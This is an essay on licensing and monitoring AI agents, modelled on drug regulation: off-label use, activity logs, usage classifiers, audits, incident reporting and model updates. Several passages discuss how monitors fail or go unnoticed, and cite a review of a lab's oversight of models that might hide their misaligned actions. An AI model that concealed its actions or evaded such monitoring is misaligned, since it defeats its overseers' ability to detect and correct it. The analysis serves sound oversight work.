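The third rule would forbid any use outside the licence until the regulator had extended the licence to cover it. Utah's contract with Doctronic, which covers only the services in the company's proposal, comes close to this.

| Case | Professional's responsibility | Register and report | Forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-meals team borrows the agent | Allowed only if a qualified person answers for each result | Allowed for up to 100 cases | Needs an extended licence |
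| Clerk asks for legal advice | Allowed for a lawyer, not for the clerk | Impractical for a single question | Agent should decline |
| Office removes the human check | Nobody is left to take responsibility | Regulator should object | Not allowed |
| Agent sends letters unasked | A fault: stop and report | A fault: stop and report | A fault: stop and report |

Conditional permission has precedents. American vets may use human medicines in animals only under specified conditions, and the FDA bans some of these uses in animals raised for food. China's 2021 law on doctors allows off-label prescribing when there is no effective or better treatment, the medical evidence supports the use and the patient consents. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* describes a 2024 survey of 146 Chinese hospitals, all of which reported some off-label use. The survey shows that the practice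 remains widespread, but not how often doctors meet the conditions. A register of agents' off-label uses could leave a similar gap in the evidence if offices ignored it, so registering a use should take only minutes and perhaps happen inside the agent itself.

I would let licensed professionals use an agent off-label for individual cases in their own field, and require other users to register new tasks or new groups of people. The regulator should forbid any change that gives the agent more permissions or weakens the checks on it, because those changes remove the safeguards that make experiments tolerable.

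The town with three caseworkers could then register its smaller office as a new setting, provided it kept the limit of ten drafts per person and a second caseworker still checked every refusal. On a day when two of the three were ill, there would be no second caseworker to check refusals, so the town would have to switch the agent off.

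## How use outside the licence would be detected

A rule that a town must switch off its agent when two caseworkers are ill matters only if somebody would notice the town ignoring it. Drug regulators mostly do not observe off-label use. An American prescription gives the drug, the dose, the quantity and the patient's name, but usually not the reason. A pharmacist who dispenses trazodone may not know whether it is for depression, which the label covers, or for insomnia, which it doesn't.

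### How researchers infer off-label prescribing

Researchers have to work out why a drug was prescribed from other records. When a patient uses her insurance, the pharmacy's bill identifies the drug and the doctor's bill gives a diagnosis code. A researcher links the two bills through the patient's insurance number, then compares the diagnoses doctors recorded for her over, say, the previous year with the approved uses on the drug's label. If none match, the researcher counts the prescription as off-label.

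This can go wrong in both directions. If a depressed patient takes trazodone only to sleep, the depression on her file makes the prescription look approved. If a doctor records only the most urgent of a patient's three complaints, an approved prescription for one of the others can look off-label. Blankart and Lichtenberg's two estimates differed greatly depending on the method used. Quebec avoids much of the guesswork by making doctors record the reason for a prescription.

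Inference is also slow. FDA did not ask for an analysis of insurance claims for the fast-acting fentanyl drugs until 2015, three years after the restricted programme began.

Illegal promotion is even harder to find in such records, because off-label prescriptions rise in the same way whether a sales representative or a good journal article persuaded the doctors. The government learned about the Neurontin scheme from a former employee. Whistleblowers also started the case in which Pfizer agreed in 2009 to pay $2.3 billion over the painkiller Bextra and other drugs. American law encourages whistleblowers by letting a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep part of what the government recovers.

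Use outside the licence should be easier to detect with an AI agent than with a drug, because everything an agent does passes through computers that can record it, while nobody records how patients take their pills at home. But those computers often belong to several organisations, and perhaps none of them has the whole record.

### What each kind of monitoring reveals

| Means | Who runs it | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
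|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on tools and permissions | Agent builder and the office's IT staff | Attempts to do something the licence forbids | New uses of the tools the agent does have |
| Customer verification | Model host or agent builder | Which organisation has the agent | What the organisation does with it |
| Agent identifiers | The builder issues them and other organisations' systems read them | Which agent and release made a request, and for which office | Work that involves no outside system |
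| Activity logs | Agent builder or office | Each action, with its time and case number | Whether a person read the draft |
| Usage classifiers | Model host or agent builder | The probable subject of each session | How the office uses the answer |
| Audits | Regulator or independent inspector | How the office really works | What happens between visits |
| Complaints | Applicants and staff, through a complaints body | Harm that somebody noticed | Harm that nobody connected with the agent |

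Permissions mainly prevent unlicensed use, but they also help reveal it. The housing-benefit agent has no access to the payment system. If that system refuses a request from the agent, either a member of staff or the agent itself has tried to go beyond the licence. One attempt may be an accident, but forty in a week from the same office would justify a phone call.

Customer verification resembles the certification of pharmacies. Before supplying the agent, the builder checks that the customer is a city housing office, which would keep out a debt collector. This check would not reveal that the school-meals team had borrowed the agent, since that team works for the same city. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that customers do some checking too. Developers would enter their most capable models in a government register before release, and anyone using one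 would have to verify that it was registered. The proposal explicitly excludes licensing, but a city could check an agent's licence in the same way.

McKernon and colleagues describe an FDA database of medical device names, models, versions and unique identifiers, which is meant to let the agency track a device throughout its life. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) recommends identifiers for AI agents that show people they are dealing with an agent and which developer is accountable for it. A licensed agent's identifier could also contain its licence number, its release and the office using it. The official income register could then reject requests from unlicensed agents and log the requests it accepts.

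That list could reveal when an agent is used outside its licence, as insurance claims did for fentanyl. The people who run the income register don't profit from selling the agent and have no backlog of applications to clear. If the agent looked up 900 different households in a month when the housing office received 600 applications, somebody would probably be using it for another purpose. The regulator could find the school-meals team this way within weeks, without reading anything the team had typed.

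An activity log is more detailed. It records which file the agent opened, which tool it used and when, and can also record when a draft appeared on a caseworker's screen and when she approved it. If the manager had installed a script to approve every draft, the log would show hundreds of approvals almost immediately after the drafts appeared. An inspector could also use the log to detect the agent that asked for newer payslips when no document was missing, by comparing its letters with the list of incomplete applications. The log is much less useful if caseworkers gradually stop paying attention, because a draft that was read carefully for four minutes looks the same in it as one left open and unread for four minutes.

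The log would be more informative if it included the reason for each session, as Quebec's prescriptions include the reason for each drug. Stein and colleagues list the "intended use case" of a request among the data governments could ask for, and give CV screening and therapy as examples. The housing agent could require a caseworker to pick a task from a short menu and enter an application number before it starts. Caseworkers will sometimes pick the wrong task, but an auditor can compare the entry with the file.

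### Sorting use without reading every conversation

A usage classifier is a program, often a language model itself, that sorts sessions into categories such as "housing benefit" or "legal advice". Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, groups conversations without predefined categories. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model then titles and describes each group. Analysts look at the groups and their sizes instead of the conversations. Clio leaves out very small groups because describing one could identify somebody.

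Anthropic has used this kind of analysis to study agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study of millions of interactions on the company's public interface for other firms' software. Software engineering made up nearly 50% of the agents' tool calls, which are individual requests by the model to use a tool. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls are to do with software engineering* reports that customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up only a few percent. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 users of its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026.

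These studies show fairly clearly that a developer can sort agent use by field on a very large scale. Enforcing a licence needs finer distinctions, because "finance" could include both calculating a housing benefit and recommending shares. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product, but on the public interface it studied individual tool calls. A single call that retrieves a household's income looks the same whether the household has applied for housing benefit or school meals.

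Clio's protection for small groups would also hide some off-label use. The office's 12 applications a year with documents in Tigrinya might never appear in the results, and one clerk's question about eviction would not appear either. I think a regulator can accept that, because its main concern should be uses that have become common without anyone testing them, and those produce large groups.

### False alarms

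Suppose an agent runs a million sessions a year across all its customers, and 1% of the sessions fall outside the licence. The builder's classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the off-label sessions. Its specificity is 99%, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of the licensed sessions.

Off-label sessions flagged: 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000

Licensed sessions flagged: 990,000 × 0.01 = 9,900

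The classifier flags 18,900 sessions, of which 9,000 (48%) are off-label, and misses another 1,000 off-label sessions. It rarely flags a licensed session by mistake, but there are 99 licensed sessions for every off-label one, so just over half of its flags are wrong. If only 0.1% of sessions were off-label, 900 of 10,890 flags would be correct, or about one in twelve.

Checking the flags by hand is feasible. At five minutes each, 18,900 flags would take 1,575 hours, most of a working year for one person. Acting on unchecked flags would be a mistake, because a builder that cut off an office after a single flag would usually be punishing licensed use.

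Counting flags by office makes them much more useful. An office with 600 licensed sessions a month should get about six false alarms. If the school-meals team adds 100 sessions, the classifier will flag about 90 of them. The total of about 96 would need explaining, even if nobody could be sure about any one flag. A few stray questions are harder to find. Five questions about eviction would raise the office's expected total only to between ten and eleven. Among 300 offices that kept to their licences, about a dozen would reach 11 flags in a given month by chance. That calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but an office with an unusual application form might set off the classifier every day.

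The regulator can also estimate how common off-label use is without deciding which flags are real. Let p be the share of sessions that are off-label and q the share that the classifier flags:

q = 0.90p + 0.01(1 − p)

Solving for p gives p = (q − 0.01) / 0.89. In the example q is 1.89%, so p is 1%. But the answer depends heavily on the classifier's error rates. If its specificity were really 98.5%, it would flag 23,850 sessions, and the same formula would put off-label use at about 1.6% instead of 1%. To measure the error rates, people would have to read a random sample of sessions, including some that the classifier had passed. They would have to do this again as use changed, because a classifier that detects legal advice may not detect an off-label use that nobody had thought of.

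### The developer has the text and the office has the context

Stein and colleagues trace which firms receive which data. The firm that makes an application receives what its users type. So does the host, the firm that runs the model on its servers, although users and application firms often expect the host to respect their privacy. One company can develop the model, host it and make the application, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Different companies can also divide this work. Microsoft, for example, has hosted a model developed by the French company Mistral. A developer that leaves the hosting to another firm may not see any of the text.

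Suppose the developer of the housing agent's model does host it, and receives a request about a family of four with an income of 1,900 a month. The developer can read the request and the answer, but it probably can't tell whether the family applied for housing benefit or school meals, whether the person asking has had the two days' training, or whether a second caseworker will check a refusal. The office knows all this, but it may not know which version of the model produced the answer, or that 40 other offices have started asking the same kind of question.

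A licence can be checked with much less than full access for everybody. Stein and colleagues argue for linking information from different firms, and here the link could be a housing-benefit application number attached to every session. Each week the builder would send those numbers to an auditor, who would compare them with the office's list of applications and ask about any that didn't match. The builder would learn nothing new about the families, and the auditor wouldn't have to read their conversations with the office.

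Matching numbers would reveal that an agent was being used for a new task or a new group of people. Somebody would have to visit to find out that a caseworker was approving drafts unread, because her sessions would all match genuine applications.

### Audits and complaints

An auditor in the office can watch caseworkers use the agent and ask who checks refusals when two people are ill. She can also put a few deliberately wrong drafts into the queue and count how many the caseworkers catch. Similarly, according to McKernon and colleagues, American laboratories that handle certain dangerous substances must already tell the government who has access to the substances and what security measures they take, and inspectors confirm the answers.

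A small audit can detect off-label use if it is common. If 1% of an office's sessions are off-label, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, by the rule of three. If only one session in 1,000 is off-label, the chance falls to 26%. The auditor also has to recognise the off-label session when she reads it, which is easier if she has the case file.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to supervise agents properly or to intervene when necessary. This is a reasonable objection to relying on yearly visits, since an office could approve drafts automatically from March to June and stop before the auditor arrives in September. The activity log would cover the missing months if the auditor could get it from the builder as well as from the office.

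Complaints can come at any time and can reveal problems that no one thought to look for. However, a family that gets a refusal may not know that an agent was involved, so the letter should give the agent's identifier and explain how to complain. Stein and colleagues suggest an ombudsman to whom citizens could report harm from AI. But few people complain about being overpaid, and families who give up on an application may never discover that the agent made a mistake.

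Staff are often best placed to complain. A caseworker would know about the manager's script on the day it started, much as a sales representative knows what the company tells doctors. She would need somewhere outside the office to report it and protection against losing her job. She probably wouldn't need a reward like those in the drug cases, because she risks less than someone who accuses a large company of fraud. But I may be underestimating how hard it is to report her own manager in an office of eight people.

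### Customers the developer cannot watch

Some business customers have agreements under which the developer does not keep their text after the model has answered. A hospital or law firm has good reasons to want this, though off-label use there could also do serious harm. The developer can still run a classifier while the model runs and count the flags, but nobody can check those flags later, and in the example above more than half would be false. A licence could let these customers keep their agreements on condition that they store the text themselves and let an auditor read a sample on their premises.

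Openly released models are harder to monitor because anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run the model without the developer. Some of this use can still be observed, as Stein and colleagues point out. Many organisations would run the model through a cloud company or on rented servers, where the host receives the data. But organisations and individuals can also run it on their own machines. There could be thousands of small hosts, and collecting usage data from all of them would be impractical.

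The regulator would then have to rely on the builder, the office and the outside systems that the agent needs. A housing agent needs official income records whether its model is open or not, so whoever runs the income register can require a valid identifier in either case. This check would not catch an agent that needs only the documents its user gives it, such as one that assesses job applications, so detection there would depend mostly on audits and complaints. The regulator could make employers responsible for any agent they use, licensed or not, as they are for the people they hire.

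Military use is both secret and high-stakes. On 28 February 2026 a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing an estimated 120 children. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that the Pentagon struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war using an AI platform that ran Anthropic's Claude. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school. He also said that this kind of use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

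Amodei may well have been right about the policy, but whether a human really decided depends on what happened inside the Pentagon. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but many teams could have worked at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular target. To find out whether a human really decided, an investigator would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, what information they had and how often they rejected one. Checking whether caseworkers read their drafts poses the same problem, but the consequences here are far worse.

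A civilian regulator could not realistically inspect a targeting system during a war. The armed forces could give the job to inspectors outside the chain of command, who would have the necessary clearance and report to a committee of the legislature. A developer could require such inspections as a condition of supplying its model, but would have little means of checking that they took place.

### How well one laboratory monitors its own agents

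Anthropic's use of its own models should be easier to monitor. As both developer and deployer, the company has the text of the interactions, employs the users and can change the software quickly. An appendix to its *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes this internal monitoring, which includes automated checks after the fact and controls that block an action before it happens.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is by three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or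 alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples omitted from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitoring themselves. They were also concerned with models that might deliberately hide what they were doing, which are harder to catch than a city employee who checks applications for school meals. Even so, a regulator should be wary of any plan that depends on a developer noticing misuse at thousands of customers when outside reviewers doubt how well a leading developer monitors its own offices.

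A monitoring system can also stop working without anyone realising, and the absence of flags then looks like good behaviour. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. The gap led the company to revise its past assessment of a risk involving chemical and biological weapons.

Regular tests would be an easy way to catch failures in the monitoring. Each week the builder could run three sessions it knows are off-label. A classifier with 90% sensitivity would miss all three only once in 1,000 times, so three misses would almost certainly mean that something had broken. The regulator should run some of these tests itself, since a builder may not want to find out that its monitoring has failed.

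### Privacy and trade secrets

In the housing office, the applicants have the most privacy to lose, and they never agreed to use an agent. Their files contain wages, illnesses and their children's names. Copying these files to a regulator would create a large new store of sensitive data to catch a few misuses. Stein and colleagues suggest collecting data from people who consent, or analysing it in ways that protect privacy. Consent suits research better than enforcement, because an office that uses its agent off-label is unlikely to volunteer its records. A regulator can do much of its routine checking with application numbers, times and tool calls. It would need the text only to investigate a discrepancy or measure a classifier's errors.

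Logging could also intrude on the caseworkers' privacy. A log that shows whether they read drafts also shows who reads slowly. A manager with a backlog might use it to hurry the careful readers, which would weaken the check the log was meant to protect. The licence could allow the auditor to see individual reading times but the manager to see only the office average.

Stein and colleagues note that companies have reason to keep usage data private, since figures on where and how people use AI could show competitors gaps in the market. They add that some openness about this data might be good for competition, and that commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety when governments promised full confidentiality in monitoring other products. They also warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor, as it was in the fentanyl programme.

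Secrecy can also limit what an outside inspector may publish. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had made no redactions to the October review, whose reviewers had seen much less.

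Usage data from a housing office is unlikely to help anyone build a better model, so a regulator should rarely have to accept redactions on that scale. It could publish how many off-label sessions each licensed agent had, how it estimated the number and what it did about them, while keeping the builder's designs and the applicants' files confidential. If it had to withhold evidence, it could follow METR's example and state whether its conclusion depended on that evidence.

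## Tracking harm after approval and handling model updates

An agent can stay within its licence and still hurt people, because tests before approval won't find every fault, just as they don't for medicines. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes a study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues of 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% of them had a safety problem serious enough for a boxed warning, a public safety communication or withdrawal, though only three were withdrawn. Downing said the risks emerged on average four years after approval, according to Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*.

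Drugs approved on incomplete evidence may need even closer watching. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of the 52 new cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020 later had at least one safety action, the first after a median of 2.2 years. That share isn't comparable with Downing's 32%, because it includes ordinary additions to the label's warnings.

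### From one report to a changed label

Pharmacovigilance, the search for harm from medicines already on sale, usually begins when one person suspects that a drug has harmed a patient. Suppose a nurse sees a man whose skin turned yellow three weeks after he started a new drug. She doesn't need proof that the drug was responsible to send the regulator a report with the drug, the dose, the dates and his other medicines.

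Staff then code the report by replacing the reporter's words with a standard term from a medical dictionary, so that a computer can count "went yellow" together with "jaundice". They add the report to a pooled database, such as Britain's Yellow Card database, and check for duplicates, since the nurse, the patient and the manufacturer may all report the same case.

Next, a computer looks for reactions that turn up unusually often with one drug. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, set out a simple way to do this. The proportional reporting ratio is the share of a drug's reports that concern a given reaction, divided by the same share for other drugs. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 reports on the new drug concern liver injury, compared with 50 of the 10,000 reports on all other drugs:

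PRR = (20 / 1,000) ÷ (50 / 10,000) = 2% ÷ 0.5% = 4

Evans and colleagues counted a result as a signal if there were at least three cases, the ratio was at least 2 and chi-squared, which measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, was at least 4. In this example, the new drug has 20 cases of liver injury. It would have about six if liver injury were equally common in both sets of reports, and the difference gives a chi-squared of about 32. A value of 4 or more turns up by chance roughly once in 20 comparisons, so a regulator that screens thousands of pairs of drugs and reactions will get many false signals. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a recent study of antibiotics in Japan, uses the same three thresholds but adds a correction for the number of comparisons.

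When Evans and colleagues tried the method on 15 newly marketed drugs, it produced 481 signals. About 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, and 13% probably came from the patients' diseases. The remaining 17% (about 80 signals) needed further work. The share of known side effects is mildly reassuring because it shows that the method finds real ones. The European Medicines Agency later found that its own statistical screening detected important problems earlier than routine methods in about 54% of cases, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *EudraVigilance Signal Detection Methods Help Detect Drug Safety Issues Earlier* (2010).

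Somebody then has to read the 20 liver reports, because a few of the patients may have had hepatitis or drunk heavily. If the drug is still suspected, the regulator can commission a study of medical records or order a trial. Depending on the result, it may add a warning to the label, restrict the drug's distribution or withdraw it.

### Why a signal is not a rate

The database does not record how many people took the drug, so the 20 reports might come from 2,000 patients or from two million. A ratio of 4 therefore does not mean that the drug makes liver injury four times as likely.

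The ratio can also change while the number of injuries stays the same. If the drug also causes a harmless rash and doctors file 1,500 reports of it, liver injury falls to 20 of 2,500 reports. The ratio drops to 1.6 and the signal disappears. If a newspaper story instead prompts doctors to report 40 old liver cases they had ignored, the ratio rises to about 11.5.

Most harm never reaches the database. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had been reported. The median share that went unreported was 94%. Even in studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

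Under-reporting affects the ratio less than it affects a count. If doctors reported 6% of every kind of reaction to every drug, both shares would be the same as if they reported every reaction. But doctors are more likely to report a reaction that is rare and dramatic and occurs soon after the first dose.

### Vioxx and Sentinel

Vioxx, a Merck painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999, caused heart attacks that doctors had little reason to report. Many of the people who took it were older patients with arthritis. A doctor may suspect a new drug when a healthy young man develops jaundice, but a heart attack in a 70-year-old smoker is easy to explain without one.

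A trial published in 2000 had already given a warning. Among its roughly 8,000 arthritis patients, 0.4% of those on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether this was true, and the FDA did not add the finding to the label until 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial in people who had had bowel polyps. In that trial, 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

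In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that would look for harm without waiting for reports. The system, Sentinel, uses the records of insurers and health systems covering more than 100 million people. These organisations keep the records on their own computers, run a program the FDA sends them, and return totals. The records show who took a drug as well as who fell ill, so the FDA can calculate the rate of illness among people who took it.

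For example, after the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. Its analysts used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, the older drug, and found that bleeding was more common on warfarin. Doctors had probably reported bleeding on dabigatran more readily because the drug was new. But comparisons in large databases can also mislead if they don't account for differences between the groups of patients, and this analysis made little allowance for them. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients did so more carefully. It found that dabigatran was associated with fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain than warfarin, but more bleeding in the stomach and intestines.

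### What to count when the product is an agent

Drug regulators collect "adverse events", meaning any harm that follows treatment, whatever the cause. An agent's regulator should do the same, because a caseworker often can't tell whether a wrongful refusal came from the model, a badly designed form or her own haste. For the housing-benefit agent, adverse events would include a wrongful refusal, an overpayment that the city later reclaims, a missed legal deadline, the disclosure of a confidential address and an outage. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments collect figures on AI downtime, as Britain's financial regulator does for payment companies.

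Each report needs a code for the mistake, the harm, the task and the release number. "Misread payslip" and "wrong income" may describe the same fault, and without a shared dictionary nobody would count them together. Even medical AI devices have no predefined standards for safety reporting, either before or after clearance, according to Ravi Parikh and colleagues, quoted in Radiology Business' *Fewer than 30% of FDA-cleared AI devices share key safety, adverse event*.

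Caseworkers will notice some errors while reading drafts, and families will notice others when they receive a refusal. The regulator could use appeal records as Sentinel uses insurance records, since the appeals body already keeps them for its own purposes. If families win 12% of their appeals against agent-assisted refusals and 5% of those against unaided ones, the regulator has reason to investigate. The difference might have other causes, though, because families who appeal are not typical and unaided caseworkers often get the complicated applications.

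It is much easier to count the applications an agent has handled than the people who have taken a drug, because the agent's log contains every application, but the number of errors is still uncertain. Suppose the office reports three wrongful refusals in a year of 7,200 applications, and an auditor rechecks a random 720 of them and finds four. That suggests about 40 wrongful refusals in the year, of which the office reported only about one in 13. The true total could be anywhere from about 11 to 100, because the sample contained only four errors.

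Public counts of AI incidents lack both a measure of total use and a check of this kind. Williams and Scurrell cite Stanford's AI Index, which counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They consider these figures severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents. They are probably right, but people also used AI far more in 2025 than in 2023, so the counts can't show whether a typical use became more dangerous.

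### What the law makes companies report

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report "serious incidents" to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report once it has found a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of learning about the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately.

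Systematic refusal of applicants from one ethnic group by the housing agent would probably qualify, but one family's refusal over a misread payslip probably would not. The duty also covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect on benefit agents until the postponed rules for such systems start in December 2027. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

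California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is aimed at much larger disasters. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computation used in training. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law covers:

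- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident;
- a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A housing agent could wrongly refuse thousands of families without triggering any of these. A licence would therefore need its own, much lower reporting threshold. The builder might report every confirmed wrongful refusal monthly, and report within a day anything that left a family homeless.

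Medical AI shows how little monitoring companies may do when nobody requires it. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues examined the FDA's documents on 692 AI devices and found that 9% included a prospective study for surveillance after release (*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, 2024). Dolin, Li and colleagues restate this as 9% of tools having a surveillance plan (*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, 2025). The figure covers only what is in the documents, so some of the other companies may monitor their products without mentioning it there. The FDA's list has since grown to about 1,450 devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

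The reporting system for devices does not make up for this. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the adverse-event data for about 950 AI devices and found the system insufficient for judging whether they are safe and effective. A nurse who can spot a cracked catheter is unlikely to notice that a program now misses 15% of cases instead of 12%.

### Three ways to watch an agent

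In its discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA describes three methods that do not depend on anyone noticing a harm: periodic re-benchmarking, clinician review of samples, and monitoring for drift.

Re-benchmarking means rerunning the pre-approval tests and comparing the scores with the original pass marks. It is cheap and can reveal changes in the agent, but not in the applicants, because the test questions stay the same. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA has noted that static benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in real use.

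In the sample review, independent clinicians would read real inputs and outputs. For the housing office, caseworkers from another city would recheck decisions. Suppose the licence allows an error rate of 2%, and the reviewers recheck 300 decisions a month and raise an alarm if they find 11 or more errors. If the true rate is still 2%, they will raise a false alarm in about 4% of months. If the rate has doubled to 4%, they will have about a two-in-three chance of detecting the increase in any one month, and about an 88% chance of detecting it within two months.

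A monthly check with a 4% false-alarm rate has about a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm over a year. Dolin and colleagues want companies to treat monitoring as a series of formal statistical tests, stating error rates like these in advance and deciding beforehand how large a drop in performance matters. Their paper covers models that predict a diagnosis or a risk, not language models, whose answers are harder to mark as right or wrong.

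Drift monitoring looks for changes in the data. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds. In the housing office, covariate shift may occur when a warehouse opens and more applicants have irregular hours, while the rules stay the same. Label shift may occur when a factory closes and a larger share of applicants qualify. Concept drift may occur when the council changes the income limit, so that last year's correct answer is now wrong. The office can detect the change in working hours from the application forms alone. But to check whether the agent's answers are still right, somebody has to work out the correct ones, which is slow and expensive.

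The FDA also asks whether software agents could do some of this monitoring, according to Innolitics. They could read every case instead of 300 a month. But a monitoring agent built on the same model as the housing agent may misread the same payslips, so Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend using a separate system for automated grading, preferably from a different model family. People should still check a sample of its grades.

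Somebody also has to pay for the monitoring. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues propose that developers monitor a product for drift and instability, and that the organisations adopting it monitor how safely it works in practice. According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association told the FDA that monitoring should not be overly burdensome and warned against extending it to lower-risk tools. An office with eight caseworkers has a stronger case for relief from this burden than a large hospital does. The developer could pay for the monthly review as a condition of its licence, provided the regulator chose the reviewers.

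### When the model changes

The comparison with drugs is least useful for handling changes after approval. A pimavanserin tablet made today contains the same molecule as one made in 2016. Drug companies do change factories and ingredients, but they have to show that the product is still equivalent, so researchers can combine ten years of reports. An agent may change several times in one year. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the parts that can change, including the model, the instructions, the guardrails and the way the product looks up information.

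The FDA's current quality rules require a company to retest a released device when the company changes the design. Lenz points out that a generative AI product may change continuously, or get worse without any distinct modification, so nothing would trigger a retest.

Builders would delay fixing faults if every change needed a new application, but if no change needed one, the licence would soon no longer match the agent. The FDA's main compromise is the predetermined change control plan. The company lists the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass and how it will assess the effects. The regulator approves the plan along with the product, and the company can then make those changes without applying again. UpDoc's plan, for example, permits six changes, which exclude replacing the language model. Covington notes that the first plans emerged as early as 2020, several years before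 Congress authorised them.

A plan for the housing-benefit agent might work like this:

| Change | What the builder must do |
|---|---|
| The city redesigns its application form | Rerun the document tests on the new form and keep a record |
| Benefit rates rise in April | Recalculate 500 past awards with no errors before the new rates take effect |
| The developer releases a new version of the model | Pass the full original test set, then run the new version unseen beside the old one for a month |
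| The agent gets access to the payment system | Apply for a new licence |

Each update should have to meet the pass mark set at the original approval. Suppose the agent scored 97% at approval, and the plan lets each new version score up to half a percentage point less than the one before. After six updates, the agent could score 94% and make twice as many errors as it did at the start, even though every update had passed. Innolitics reports that the FDA's paper uses the pre-release assessment as the baseline for a modified device.

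An update can introduce new errors even when the overall score stays the same or rises. On a test set of 2,000 applications, the old version might get 1,940 right and the new one 1,950. The new version could have corrected 40 mistakes and made 30 new ones. If all 30 affect pensioners, the update has made pensioners worse off while raising the average. The builder should therefore compare the two versions case by case.

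The test set also becomes less reliable over time, because developers may tune the agent until it passes and test questions can end up in a model's training data. The regulator could replace some of the cases each year and keep the new ones secret, but it would then have to show that they are as hard as the old ones, since an agent's score could also rise because the test got easier.

### Updates from an outside supplier

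If an agent's builder rents the language model from another company, that company can alter the model overnight, and the agent's version number may stay the same.

Innolitics advises companies to negotiate contracts that require the supplier to give advance notice of changes and to keep serving one fixed version, which is called "version pinning". A small builder may have too little bargaining power to get either term. The supplier may also make changes that it doesn't consider a new version, such as altering a safety filter.

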